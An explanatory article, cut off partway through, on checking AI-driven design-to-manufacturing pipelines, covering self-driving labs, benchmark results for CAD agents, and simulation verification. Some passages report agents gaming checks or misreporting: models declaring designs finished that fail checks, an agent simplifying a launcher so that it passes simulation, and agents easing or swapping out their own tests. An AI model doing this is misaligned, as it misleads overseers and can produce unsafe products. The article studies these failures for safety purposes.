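# Verifying and supervising AI pipelines that design and manufacture without human review

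## What an unreviewed design-to-manufacturing pipeline is

An unreviewed design-to-manufacturing pipeline is a chain of software and machines that turns a stated requirement into a finished, tested object without anyone examining the individual design. The object may be a metal part, a molecule or a strand of DNA. Software proposes a design, a simulation or learned model predicts how it will behave, more software writes the instructions for the equipment, and robots make and measure the object. For a long time, an engineer or chemist checked the work between steps, such as by looking over a drawing before it went to the machinist or reading a recipe before anyone followed it. Software now covers enough of the steps that an operator can connect them end to end, with no human review unless someone deliberately adds it back.

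Chemistry and biology have gone furthest with such pipelines. In their "self-driving laboratories", software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. The first published system to optimise a chemical reaction this way dates to 1988, according to *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025). It used a robotic arm and a spectrophotometer, and raised yields by adjusting the quantity of one reagent or the reaction time. Software can now do more of the work, since language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can also draft the procedure and write the control code.

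### From request to finished product

Such a pipeline might make a bracket that must hold a 20-kilogram pump on a wall, or a dye that must absorb light of a particular colour. The bracket is an invented example, but the dye resembles those that a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by Tobias and Wahab, already designs and makes. Its software designs molecules to have a chosen absorption wavelength, a chosen lipophilicity (how readily the molecule dissolves in fat rather than water) and slow breakdown under light and oxygen.

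The first step is to turn the customer's request into written requirements. For the bracket these are a load, bolt positions, a material and a maximum weight, and for the dye they are a wavelength, a solubility, a quantity and a purity. When people did this step, an experienced engineer would ask about what the customer had left out, such as whether the pump vibrates or whether someone might stand on the bracket. A chemist would ask what the dye was for, and sometimes whether anyone ought to make it.

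Design software turns the requirements into a geometry file for the bracket and a molecular structure for the dye. People used to catch problems at this stage almost at a glance, such as a wall too thin to print, a bolt head that no spanner can reach, or a chemical group known to be explosive.

The design then goes to simulation. Finite element analysis, which divides a shape into small elements and computes stress and deflection across them, predicts how the bracket bends. A surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow calculation or an experiment, predicts which wavelengths of light the dye absorbs. Both methods produce a handful of numbers. The engineer's job was to ask whether the loads and fixings in the simulation matched the real ones, and to do a rough hand calculation to see if the answer was in the right range. The chemist asked whether the surrogate model had been trained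 on similar molecules.

If the numbers pass, software writes the machine instructions. For a milled or printed bracket, these are thousands of lines of G-code that specify positions and speeds. For the dye, a planning program works backwards from the target to chemicals that suppliers sell, and another program turns the route into equipment steps, perhaps in XDL, a language for describing procedures to synthesis robots. A machinist would run the first part slowly with a hand near the stop button, and a chemist would read through the quantities, order of addition and temperatures and think about what gas might come off.

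At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a scientist and a systems engineer could once spend weeks on this handoff, refining an experiment for a robot named Big Kahuna (PNNL, 2026). The scientist didn't necessarily know the instrument, nor the engineer the experiment, so they spent much of that time translating between the two. This also meant that two people with different knowledge read the same steps, and a pipeline that automates the translation loses that second reading. According to *AutoLabs*, a paper on a similar system, Coscientist, which is built on the language model GPT-4, already breaks a synthesis goal into steps, looks up the hardware documentation and sends commands to the equipment.

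Next, somebody loads the metal powder or reagent bottles. An operator used to check that the label matched the plan, that the guard was shut and that nothing smelled or sounded wrong once the run began. Afterwards, an inspector measured the bracket and tested it under load until satisfied, or a chemist used the spectrum to judge whether the vial held the dye or a by-product. The object then went to the customer. The measurements used to go into a notebook, but in an automated pipeline they also go back to the design software.

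### The loop, and two kinds of checking

That return path makes the chain a loop, which chemists call design-make-test-analyse. Biologists call a nearly identical cycle design-build-test-learn, and a single project can need hundreds of rounds of it over months or years, according to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses the loop to distinguish a self-driving laboratory from ordinary laboratory automation. The system must select experiments, interpret them and use that interpretation to select the next ones. The loop also matters for safety because a bad measurement distorts later designs, not just the one decision about one object that it would spoil in a one-way chain.

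People often confuse verification and validation, two kinds of checking in engineering. Verification means checking that an output meets its written requirements, or that a calculation was done correctly. Validation means checking the requirements or the model against the physical world to see whether they are the right ones.

Suppose the bracket is required to carry 400 newtons, about twice the weight of the pump, and bend less than a millimetre. The simulation predicts 0.6 millimetres. Software can verify that 0.6 is less than 1, and a second program can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Hanging a 400-newton load from a printed bracket and measuring a bend of 0.6 millimetres would validate the simulation for that load. But the pump's motor turns 50 times a second, which is close to a natural frequency of the bracket with the pump bolted on, so the bracket shakes and cracks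 after a month. The written requirements included nothing about vibration, so the bracket passed every check against them. Finding this fault requires either a test with a running pump or a reviewer who has mounted pumps before, and an unreviewed pipeline has no reviewer.

### Three arrangements that share the word "autonomous"

Most published scales of autonomy measure how much of the work the machines do. Tobias and Wahab adapted a five-level scale from the one for self-driving cars. At Level 3, where they place most present laboratories, the system runs repeated cycles and needs people only to handle anomalies. At Level 4, it also writes protocols and revises its own hypotheses. At Level 5, people would only set high-level goals, keep the machines supplied and collect the results. No laboratory had reached this level when their review appeared in July 2025. A second scale in the same review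 rates hardware and software separately, and the rating depends partly on whether a person or a computer sets the range of options and chooses experiments within it.

These scales are useful for comparing laboratories, but they do not specify who, if anyone, reviews a design before a machine makes it. A Level 4 laboratory could have a chemist approving every run, or nobody. What people do in the process is therefore more informative for judging safety than the laboratory's level.

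Under approval of each action, the pipeline stops before every consequential step until a person agrees, so it can go no faster than that person. Under supervised running, the machines continue unless a person watching the screens and alarms halts them. The protection depends on that person noticing a problem in time, but they mostly see the equipment and may never open the design file. Under unreviewed running, no person sees the individual design before the object is made. People still choose the goal, the automatic checks and the operating limits (the written range of materials, temperatures, quantities and motions within which the pipeline may run), and they may read the results afterwards.

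One facility can combine these arrangements. Technicians can supervise the robots closely while nobody reviews the designs, and a visitor who saw the technicians might well conclude that people were checking the work. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a paper on biosecurity, defines an automated biological laboratory partly as one whose operators mainly do maintenance and support machine-generated protocols, and do not make independent experimental decisions. Under the same definition, people and organisations remain accountable for safety.

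### How far practice has come

The largest documented case comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that runs a robotic laboratory for remote users. In February 2026 they announced that GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis by 40%. This technique makes proteins in extracted cell contents instead of living cells, and the recipe has dozens of interacting ingredients. The companies tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The accompanying preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), reports that 29,527 of those mixtures belonged to the six main rounds, which took six months.

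GPT-5 wrote each design as a file describing one plate, with 78 recipes in four copies each. An automatic check rejected files that broke rules on layout, controls, volumes or available stock. Because some would fail, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed. Depending on the round, the designs that passed were ranked by another language model, scored with a rubric, or picked at random. Ginkgo's software turned the chosen files into robot runs and sent the measurements back.

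Smith and colleagues describe no step at which a person had to approve a plate, so the recipes came close to running unreviewed, although people sometimes looked at them. When GPT-5 specified a negative volume of water, Ginkgo's staff noticed and ran the experiments anyway, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Two of the 480 plates in the main rounds were fundamentally flawed, one because of a wrong unit conversion, and the team discovered this only after running them.

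Thirty-six thousand recipes in six months is about 200 a day, too many for anyone to read carefully. But the same work came to about three plates a day, which one person could have looked over, though not in depth. Approving whole campaigns would have taken even less time, so the volume of designs alone does not show that human review was impractical.

People did a great deal in this project:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that drive the robots, a job the team deliberately withheld from GPT-5.
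- They prepared, loaded and unloaded the reagents, and monitored the laboratory remotely.
- They reformulated stock solutions that were precipitating or dispensing badly, and bought new reagents that GPT-5 had suggested.
- After the first three rounds they changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract.

The last item makes the headline result harder to interpret. Performance jumped in the next round, but in that round GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the preprint describing the record it was trying to beat. Smith and colleagues credit all of these changes together, and their design cannot separate the effects. The 40% figure compares $422 per gram, from small tubes that staff ran by hand, with $698 per gram, from another laboratory's published results. The two were not run side by side. The work optimised a single fluorescent test protein, and when the team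 tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, six reached levels visible on a standard gel. Every author was a current or former employee of the two companies, which paid for the work, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* covered it. The result is still impressive, and Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory held the earlier record, told Scientific American it was "a pretty big deal". But it is evidence about a model choosing recipes within limits that people had built and kept repairing.

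AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives language models more of the work. They also write the procedure and the code for the instruments, which Ginkgo left to people. People still restock the reagents and consumables and maintain the machines. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the system encoded digital data as DNA, synthesised and stored the strands, read them back and recovered the data without error, in 11,382 equipment operations.

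*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, an earlier preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes a pipeline in which one program drafts a procedure, another checks it against the reagents in stock, a third writes the control code, and a fourth runs it and returns the results. In a test that detects particular genetic sequences in a sample, the first version of the code left out a reagent transfer, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells. The code-writing program found the gap by comparing its code with the instrument descriptions, and corrected it. A technician reading the steps would probably have caught it too. This is encouraging, but one caught error doesn't show how many others were missed. The person requesting the test had also supplied the threshold for a positive result, a human judgement that everything downstream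 depends on.

Mechanical fabrication has striking demonstrations, but there is less public information about who checked what. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, announced in 2024 that it had test-fired a 3D-printed copper rocket engine whose geometry its software, Noyron, had generated from a specification. Engineers had written the design rules into Noyron beforehand, and people printed, finished and fired the engine. The demonstration shows that software can replace the draughtsman, but it gives little evidence of how closely anyone examined the file before printing. The test firing was also a check in itself, and an ordinary part such as a bracket might never be tested that way.

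In all these cases people still choose the goal, and Ginkgo's founders stressed to WKNO that people must supply the questions and constraints. People also still fill and fix the machines. Even the top hardware level in Tobias and Wahab's review leaves restocking, resetting and maintenance to people. But someone who loads the bottles can see them without having any particular reason to know what the software will use them to make.

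### Four kinds of harm

A product can fail in use, as the bracket does when it cracks under the running pump. Accidents can also happen during production, such as when the reaction that makes the dye overheats or a cutting tool drives into a clamp. The product's design may be sound in these production accidents, so checking it more closely would not prevent them.

A pipeline can also make something that nobody should make, such as a toxic agent or a dangerous virus. Quality tests won't catch such a product, because it does harm by working as specified. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* raises the possibility that instruments linked under one controller could synthesize pathogens that no single instrument could. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told WKNO that he worries about people with little or no scientific training running experiments with questionable goals.

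The remaining harm comes from a false result fed back into the loop, which can happen without anything breaking. King warns that automated science could "automate error". At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders, software plans a synthesis, robots heat the ingredients, and the software interprets the X-ray measurements and uses them to choose the next recipe. If it misinterprets the measurements for one powder, the error also affects that choice. Tobias and Wahab report that the A-Lab succeeded with 71 to 74% of the materials it attempted. But Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that the 2023 *Nature* paper that made the A-Lab famous later needed correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims.

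## Checking a generated design against its requirements

Software can check a design only against measurable requirements. A customer's request for a bracket "strong enough for the pump" therefore has to be turned into a requirement that specifies a quantity, a limit, the conditions under which the limit applies and the method for checking it. For example, the bracket must bend less than one millimetre under 400 newtons according to finite element analysis. Similarly, "a good red" for the dye has to become an absorption peak within a stated range of wavelengths, in a stated solvent, as predicted by a stated model. Somebody has to choose these numbers or let software choose them, and every later check will enforce them even if they are wrong.

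### From a brief to a list of checks

Hephaestus-CCX, a set of 50 engineering briefs with matching automatic checks, shows the conversion in unusual detail. Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, released it in May (CAD is computer-aided design). One brief asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle, welded from steel tube. The frame must survive impacts of four to six times the force of gravity, a rollover and a bump at the wheel hub. The brief expands into six requirements, including these four:

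| Quantity | Limit | Loads applied | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside diameter of the main tubes | 25.4 mm | none | measurement of the geometry file |
| Highest stress in the tubes | at most 246.7 MPa | load cases 1 to 4 | static finite element analysis |
| Movement at the driver's helmet | at most 25 mm | load cases 1 and 4 | static finite element analysis |
| Buckling load factor | at least 1.5 | load case 4 (rollover) | buckling analysis |

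The stress limit is 246.7 megapascals, which is the stress at which this steel starts to deform permanently (370 megapascals) divided by a safety factor of 1.5. The buckling factor is the multiple of the rollover load at which a tube would suddenly bow sideways. It needs a separate check because a slender tube can buckle while its stress is still well under the limit.

The software runs the analysis in CalculiX, a free program, and compares the output with the limits. The designer must label which faces carry loads and which are fixed. If a label is on the wrong face, CalculiX solves a different problem. This is one of the errors a simulation can contain even when it runs cleanly.

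Son and colleagues graded each brief by how many of the necessary numbers its source supplied. Some engineering standards publish all of them. Some student competitions supply only a scenario, so the researchers worked out the loads themselves from common practice. A pipeline that accepts customer requests will mostly receive briefs like these, so much of the engineering judgement will go into writing the checks. The researchers also ran every set of checks on a reference design built by hand, and dropped any brief where a check failed to run. This takes little effort and is worth copying, because a check that is skipped without warning looks the same as one that passes.

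Even a specification full of numbers can be ambiguous. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), a mechanical engineer graded 81 generated parts without seeing the software's verdicts. The engineer and the software disagreed on 14 parts, ten of which came from the specification for a single L-shaped bracket. It gave a base of 60 by 40 millimetres and a wall 8 millimetres thick, but did not make clear whether the wall stood inside the 40 millimetres or was added to it, so the bracket could be either 40 or 48 millimetres deep. A machinist would have asked which was meant, but a pipeline will make one of the two unless it includes a step that detects the ambiguity and stops.

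### How often designs pass

Son and colleagues gave the 50 briefs to agents, meaning language models that write code, run tools and act on the results. They used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, each at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 first attempts. None of these designs met all of its requirements. The best configuration for single parts met 32.7% of requirements on average, and the best for assemblies met 15.0%.

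The agents then received a report from the simulation and tried again. Their next 400 submissions included one complete pass, but the average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief and spent an average of 68 minutes per brief. It finished with 9 complete passes out of 50 and met 60.5% of requirements.

These scores reflect both engineering faults and labelling faults, as the nine successful repairs show. A steel column was too slender and passed after the agent rebuilt it as four braced posts. A roll-protection structure was strong enough but much too heavy. A spacecraft panel also had ample strength but weighed about 70 kilograms per square metre, while the passing version weighed 4.2. In three designs (a prosthetic leg and two building structures), the physics was already mostly acceptable, but the files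 lacked a mass figure or used names that the checker could not match.

The result of zero out of 400 therefore overstates how many of these objects would have broken. A pipeline should still reject a design whose mass it cannot establish, but the operator should count these rejections separately, because fixing them takes better file handling, not better engineering. The setup around the model also matters. When Son and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through different agent software, it achieved one complete pass on a first attempt. They ran each configuration once and give no error bars, so small differences between models mean little.

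### Why a convincing shape proves little

Much of the earlier research on generated CAD avoided these difficulties by scoring a design by how closely it resembled a reference shape. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume occupied by at least one of them, so identical shapes score 1.

Suppose the pump bracket has a flat plate 100 by 60 by 8 millimetres with four 8-millimetre bolt holes, and the software puts one hole a millimetre out of place. The score is still about 0.997, but with ordinary bolts in close-fitting holes, the bracket may be impossible to mount on the wall. A cruder version of the measure compares only the boxes that enclose the two shapes, and it gives the faulty bracket a perfect 1. Both versions can also give a sound bracket a lower score because its shape differs from the reference. *Physics-in-the-Loop*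 (2026), a paper on simulation-guided CAD, likewise objects that similarity scores don't capture whether a part can carry its load.

Pictures help somewhat more. When Son and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a review of its design from 21 angles, including X-ray views, the share of requirements it met rose from 19.4% to 29.3%. But five of the nine repairs described above involved nothing visible in the shape. The spacecraft panel, for example, looked much the same before and after its repair, although its weight had been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

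Most manufacturing requires a watertight solid, meaning a closed surface with no gaps, but a design can meet this condition and still fail its other requirements. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on 300 parts each. The 2,400 attempts produced 1,030 valid solids, of which 58.1% broke at least one stated requirement or manufacturing rule. That percentage is probably out of date, because the models were older ones such as GPT-5.2 and had only one try at each part. Even with newer models, checking that a solid is valid will not detect misplaced bolt holes.

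Singh and colleagues also changed a dimension in each design and rebuilt it. In one program, the parameter for the radius of a flange also moved the bolt circle and the base of a cone. The part looked fine at its default size, but at the smallest setting the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference. A generated design that will be sold in several sizes therefore has to be checked at each size.

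In chemistry, the equivalent of checking that a solid is watertight is checking that every atom in a proposed dye has a permissible number of bonds. Software can do this easily, but it does not establish that the molecule is stable, absorbs the right colour or can be made. Laboratory files can also pass automatic checks and still be wrong, as with the Ginkgo plate, which passed the automatic rules despite a wrong unit conversion.

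An agent's claim that its design is finished is no substitute for checking the design. Rodrigues and colleagues had four models attempt 13 simple design tasks, such as washers, flanges and stepped shafts. When the models wrote the design in one go, they declared it finished in 98% of attempts, but 14.1% of attempts produced a valid, plausible part that failed a check. Requiring the agent to receive measurements of its final shape before it could declare success cut that figure to 3.2%. The rule seems to have mattered more than the measurements, because agents that received the same measurements but could still declare success without checking their last revision produced such parts in 14 of 156 attempts, compared with 5 of 156 under the rule.

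### Whether the mechanism works

All the checks so far concern shapes that stay still or bend slightly. A lock, clamp or winch also has to perform an action, often several times in a row. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunCADBench, which covers 46 kinds of mechanism, including a hinged toolbox, an alarm clock and a coin sorter.

Checking a generated design is difficult because the test depends on the design. An alarm clock driven by a falling weight needs a test that raises the weight, while one with a mainspring needs a test that winds it. Zhang and colleagues set a fixed, general template for each of 46 mechanisms, listing the operations, the observations and what counts as a pass. A separate agent then works out which part of the design is the handle, where to apply the load and what to measure. This agent is not allowed to change the design, and an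 ordinary program computes the pass or fail result from the recorded forces and positions. If someone asks for a mechanism outside the 46, the designing agent also drafts the template, and the separate agent reviews it.

These results involve much newer models than Son and colleagues had. Each model had three hours for one attempt at each task:

| Complexity of the task | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
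|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (11 tasks) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium (20 tasks) | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| High (15 tasks) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All 46 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

Fable's 32 out of 46 is impressive, and the zero passes from May are no longer the state of the art. The two benchmarks test different things, though. FunCADBench simulates mostly rigid parts pushing on one another, so a mechanism could pass and then snap in use. Some tests also don't check whether the object serves its purpose. For example, the scissors have to open and close repeatedly but don't have to cut anything.

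Repeated operation caught faults that a single trial would have missed. Fable designed a gripper that passed Fable's own development test by grasping a block, holding it under load and releasing it. In the formal test, the block tipped over after the first release, and the gripper missed it on the second grasp. Fable widened the pads and the support, and the next version completed both cycles.

### Whether anyone can make it

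A design can carry its loads and move correctly and still be impossible to manufacture. Wall thickness is the easiest manufacturability check because software can measure it directly from the solid model. Singh and colleagues required walls at least 1 millimetre thick, holes at least 2 millimetres across, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. They describe these limits as general screens, not certification, because the right limits depend on the material and the process; a wall that a metal printer can build may be too thin to cast.

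Tool access takes more work to check. A milling cutter has to reach each surface from a direction the machine allows, without its holder hitting the rest of the part, and it cannot cut an internal corner with a radius smaller than the cutter's. Software can look for collisions by sweeping a model of the cutter over the shape. The same kind of check should cover the spanner used later to tighten the bolts.

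Tolerance build-up occurs when the errors in individual parts add up in an assembly. Suppose three spacers, each 20 millimetres thick and accurate to within 0.1 millimetres, must fit in a slot 60.2 millimetres wide, also accurate to within 0.1. The nominal gap is 0.2 millimetres. In the worst case, the four errors total 0.4 millimetres and the spacers do not fit. Engineers often use a less strict calculation, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, because four independent errors rarely all reduce the gap. This gives a total error of 0.2 millimetres, equal to the nominal gap, so by this calculation the spacers just fit.

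In an automated pipeline, however, one machine may print all three spacers. If a calibration error makes each spacer 0.1 millimetres too thick, the stack measures 60.3 millimetres and will not fit a perfect slot. The gentler calculation misses this because it assumes that the spacers' errors are independent. A pipeline should use the worst-case sum for dimensions that come from the same machine, at least until somebody has measured how that machine's errors behave.

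*ASSEMCAD* (2026), a paper on generating whole assemblies from text, describes stranger faults, including bolts mated to gear teeth, solids that touch but aren't joined, and holes that are labelled in the file although the cutting operation failed. Type rules can prevent the first fault, for instance by allowing bolts to mate only with holes. Detecting the missing hole requires checking the geometry itself, because a test that reads only the labels will miss it. Models are also poor at working out how parts connect. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the best model identified the correct faces and joint type on its first guess for 23.3% of pairs of parts.

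According to Zhang and colleagues, *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 106 designs, covers both manufacturing constraints and multi-part assemblies, but part of its scoring relies on a vision model that scores drawings. Such a model might detect that a table has no way to attach its legs, but a pipeline should check wall thicknesses and clearances by measuring the solid itself.

### The requirement nobody wrote

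Everything above assumes that the list of requirements is complete. One of the sample briefs in Hephaestus-CCX asks for a titanium bracket that bolts to the casing of a jet engine. Two of its five checks limit stress, by different rules, and the other three limit movement, mass and the risk of buckling. All the loads are static. But a bracket on a jet engine also shakes for thousands of hours, and repeated loads can crack metal at stresses far below what would break it in a single load. A design could therefore pass all five checks and still fail from this kind of cracking, known as fatigue.

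This is a fair simplification in a benchmark, and other briefs in the set include fatigue limits. Son and colleagues also list some analyses that their simulation can't evaluate, such as crack growth and radiation dose. A production pipeline should keep the same kind of list, but it should stop until somebody has dealt with each item by other means.

Corrosion is easy to miss because it depends on the surroundings. An aluminium bracket with stainless steel bolts may last for decades in a dry cupboard but corrode around the bolts near the sea, even though its geometry file is the same in both cases. Similarly, a requirement that a dye be 98% pure doesn't specify what the other 2% can be, so the dye could meet it with traces of either a harmless solvent or a toxic starting material.

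Requirements can also omit foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted. FunCADBench's published requirements for a baby stroller cover rolling, steering, braking and folding, but not a child catching their fingers in the folding joint or a parent tipping the stroller backwards by hanging heavy shopping from the handle. No model produced a passing stroller in the single-attempt runs, and a pass would not have shown whether the design prevents either accident.

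Even careful people often leave out checks when they write the list. Partway through their study, Rodrigues and colleagues audited their checker, tightened it and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen attempts that had passed now failed, and none changed the other way. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set, even though the parts were simple and the researchers had written the specifications so that software could check them.

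Three practices should help, although the direct evidence for the first two is thin. The first is a requirement library, a standing list for each class of product in which every item applies unless somebody records a reason to leave it out. For wall brackets, the list might include vibration, repeated loading, mixed metals, overload by a person's weight, and sharp edges. Son and colleagues gave their agents something similar, a planning guide with checklists on loads, materials, interfaces and safety. The guide raised the share of requirements met by an average of 3.9 percentage points for the Claude models and 0.3 for the GPT models. But those figures cover only requirements already in the brief, so they don't show whether a checklist uncovers missing ones.

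Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, what would follow and what would reveal the problem in time. For a pump bracket, the harm might be the pump falling on someone. Cracked welds or loose bolts could cause that, and vibration could cause either. A language model can draft such a list, and may well include items that a tired engineer would miss, but somebody who knows how people use the product should still review it. One review can cover a whole family of brackets, so the time it takes does not grow with the number of designs. This makes it a better use of an engineer's time than glancing at every geometry file.

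The remaining practice is to have someone or something other than the designing agent write the tests, and there is evidence for it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Grok a simulator and let them choose their own tests, the models completed 8 and 10 of the 46 tasks, respectively. With the fixed templates, the separate test agent and detailed feedback, they completed 22 and 19. Part of the gap may come from the evaluation, because another agent had to adapt the self-tested designs afterwards, and a design did not pass if its adaptation was incomplete.

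The individual cases are more persuasive. Astra tested a clock's timekeeping and its striker separately, but never ran the sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the delivered clock, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. Grok's loaded test of a ratchet screwdriver crashed numerically, so Grok replaced it with a short run that worked and never went back to check whether the screwdriver drove a screw. Grok did not claim success based on the short run, but a pipeline that checked only for a completed test could have accepted that run.

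Tests may be less independent of the designer than they look. In FunCADBench, the designing agent may ask for changes to some test conditions, and for a windscreen wiper it obtained gentler motor control and a longer observation period before the design passed. This was reasonable because the system recorded the change and kept the required sweep and speed, but under a looser rule an agent could make its own tests easier to pass. GPT-6 Astra also set up the final tests for every model's designs, including its own. It did not come first, so there is no obvious sign that the tests favoured it, but if designer and tester share a blind spot, the tests will miss it too. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks at once. Using a different model for the tests reduces the risk, and a person should write at least some of the tests for a product that can hurt someone.

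### Whether more feedback will close the gap

For written requirements, the agents seem mostly to need more rounds of feedback. In the longest run by Son and colleagues, GPT-5.5 went from meeting 38.8% of requirements to 60.5%, and one of the larger gains came when the reports began to include the size and location of each failure. Grok completed 19 of the 46 mechanisms in one attempt, 24 with eight attempts that could not see one another, and 36 with eight that shared their records. The content of the feedback also matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues reduced it to pass or fail, Astra's completions fell from 22 to none, largely because it stopped early. Newer models will probably do better.

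However, a pass means less when an agent can keep submitting designs. If each faulty design has a 2% chance of passing the checks, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten different faulty designs passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The agent also learns what the checks measure. In one of the nine repairs, a launcher for a robot competition passed after the agent replaced the detailed mechanism with a simpler solid body that was easier to simulate. Its stress and movement were within limits, but Son and colleagues report no test of whether it could still launch objects. It is sensible to keep some tests out of the loop, run them once on the final design, and send any failure to a person instead of the agent.

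Feedback doesn't help when a requirement is missing, and it may make the omission more dangerous. Cautious engineers often use more metal in a bracket than their calculations require, and the extra metal sometimes supports a load that nobody thought of. An agent with a weight limit and ten rounds of simulation will find that extra metal and remove it. Son and colleagues say that nobody should manufacture designs from their system without independent review by a professional engineer.

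## Deciding whether a simulation result can be trusted

Most automatic checks on a design compare a number from a simulation, such as a predicted bend of 0.6 millimetres in the pump bracket, with a limit. To decide whether to trust that number, an engineer asks whether the computer solved its equations accurately, then whether the equations describe the real bracket, and finally how far off the answer could be. The order matters because an inaccurate solution of a poor model can still match a measurement if the two errors happen to cancel.

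The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has published guidance on all three questions. *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2025) is the current edition of V&V 10, a 2019 standard that ASME reaffirmed in 2025. It is meant to give engineers a common language, a conceptual framework and general guidance, so software cannot simply run it as a procedure. *Overview of the Guide for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics*, which describes an earlier version, put a step-by-step standard "many years in the future". According to ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio Brochure* (2026), the original guide has since grown into a family of standards that also covers fluid flow, heat transfer and medical devices. ASME has scheduled a new edition of one of them, *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification in Verification and Validation* (2022),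 for 2026.

NASA has its own rules in its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024). Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* counts 43 mandatory requirements. Engineers must rate both the model and its results from 0 to 4, according to ESRD, a company that sells simulation software. For validation, a 4 means that all the model's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full range of operation. These ratings describe how thorough the work was, so a model rated 4 isn't twice as accurate as one rated 2, and a rating can't be converted into an error in megapascals. A NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

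For a pipeline, the standards are most useful for deciding what evidence the simulations of a new class of product need. Each design in that class then needs quantitative checks.

### Whether the computer solved the equations accurately

A finite element analysis divides an object into small elements, which together are called a mesh. Smaller elements usually give a more accurate answer, but the analysis takes longer because halving their size in all three directions produces eight times as many. A single run doesn't show how much the answer would change on a finer mesh, so a careful engineer repeats the analysis on at least three meshes of different fineness.

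Suppose the highest stress in the bracket comes out as 180, 195 and 200 megapascals on three meshes, each with elements half the size of the one before. The limit is 201, so the bracket passes on the finest mesh. But the stress rose by 15 and then by 5, so the second refinement added a third as much as the first. If this continues, further refinements will add 1.67, 0.56 and so on, for a total of 2.5. The best estimate is therefore 202.5 megapascals, and the bracket fails.

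The general formula is known as Richardson extrapolation:

S ≈ S₃ + (S₃ − S₂) / (rᵖ − 1), where rᵖ = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₃ − S₂)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the stresses from the coarsest mesh to the finest, r is the refinement factor (2 here), and p is the rate at which the error shrinks. In the example, rᵖ is 15/5 = 3, so p is about 1.58 and S is 200 + 5/2 = 202.5.

Software can apply this formula to every design, but it should check the inputs first. At a perfectly sharp internal corner the theoretical stress is infinite, so finer meshes just give higher numbers. If the three results were 180, 195 and 215 megapascals, the formula would return 135, which is lower than any of them, and the design would pass comfortably. The software should therefore confirm that the changes between results are shrinking before it applies the formula, and reject the result if they aren't. It should also keep the decimals.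 If the results were rounded to 180, 195 and 200, the extrapolated value could be anywhere from 200.8 to 205.

Very coarse meshes can also give a misleading trend. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, analyses a plain wall with a known exact answer. With two elements along each edge, one method of calculating the bending moment from the stresses gave a third of the correct value. At one location, the error was larger with four elements per edge than with two, and it took 32 to get within 5%. The software should therefore use at least three meshes and, if the trend is erratic, discard the coarsest and add a finer one.

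### Whether the equations describe the real object

Refining the mesh brings the answer closer to the exact solution of the model's equations, but it doesn't correct the equations if they are wrong. The bracket's model might hold the back plate perfectly rigid, when the real plate is bolted to soft plaster that gives slightly. It might also assume that the metal springs back fully, when part of it has begun to yield.

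Some of these faults show up if the software repeats the analysis with a more detailed model. ESRD describes a hierarchy of models. The simplest assumes small movements and perfectly elastic material. It is a special case of a model that allows large movements, which is itself a special case of one that also allows permanent deformation. If the answer changes a lot at the next level up, the simpler model was not good enough. However, a more detailed model will not reveal that the plaster is soft, so somebody also has to load a real bracket on a real wall.

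Chemistry simulations can also converge on a wrong answer. Software that predicts a dye's colour from quantum mechanics represents the electrons with a set of mathematical functions, and adding functions has much the same effect as refining a mesh. The prediction settles as functions are added, but with a common method (time-dependent density functional theory) it can still be off by 0.2 electronvolts or more because the theory is approximate. For a dye predicted to absorb at 500 nanometres, an error of up to 0.2 electronvolts in either direction means the true value could lie anywhere from about 463 to 544 nanometres, a range wide enough to change the colour noticeably.

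### How uncertain the answer is

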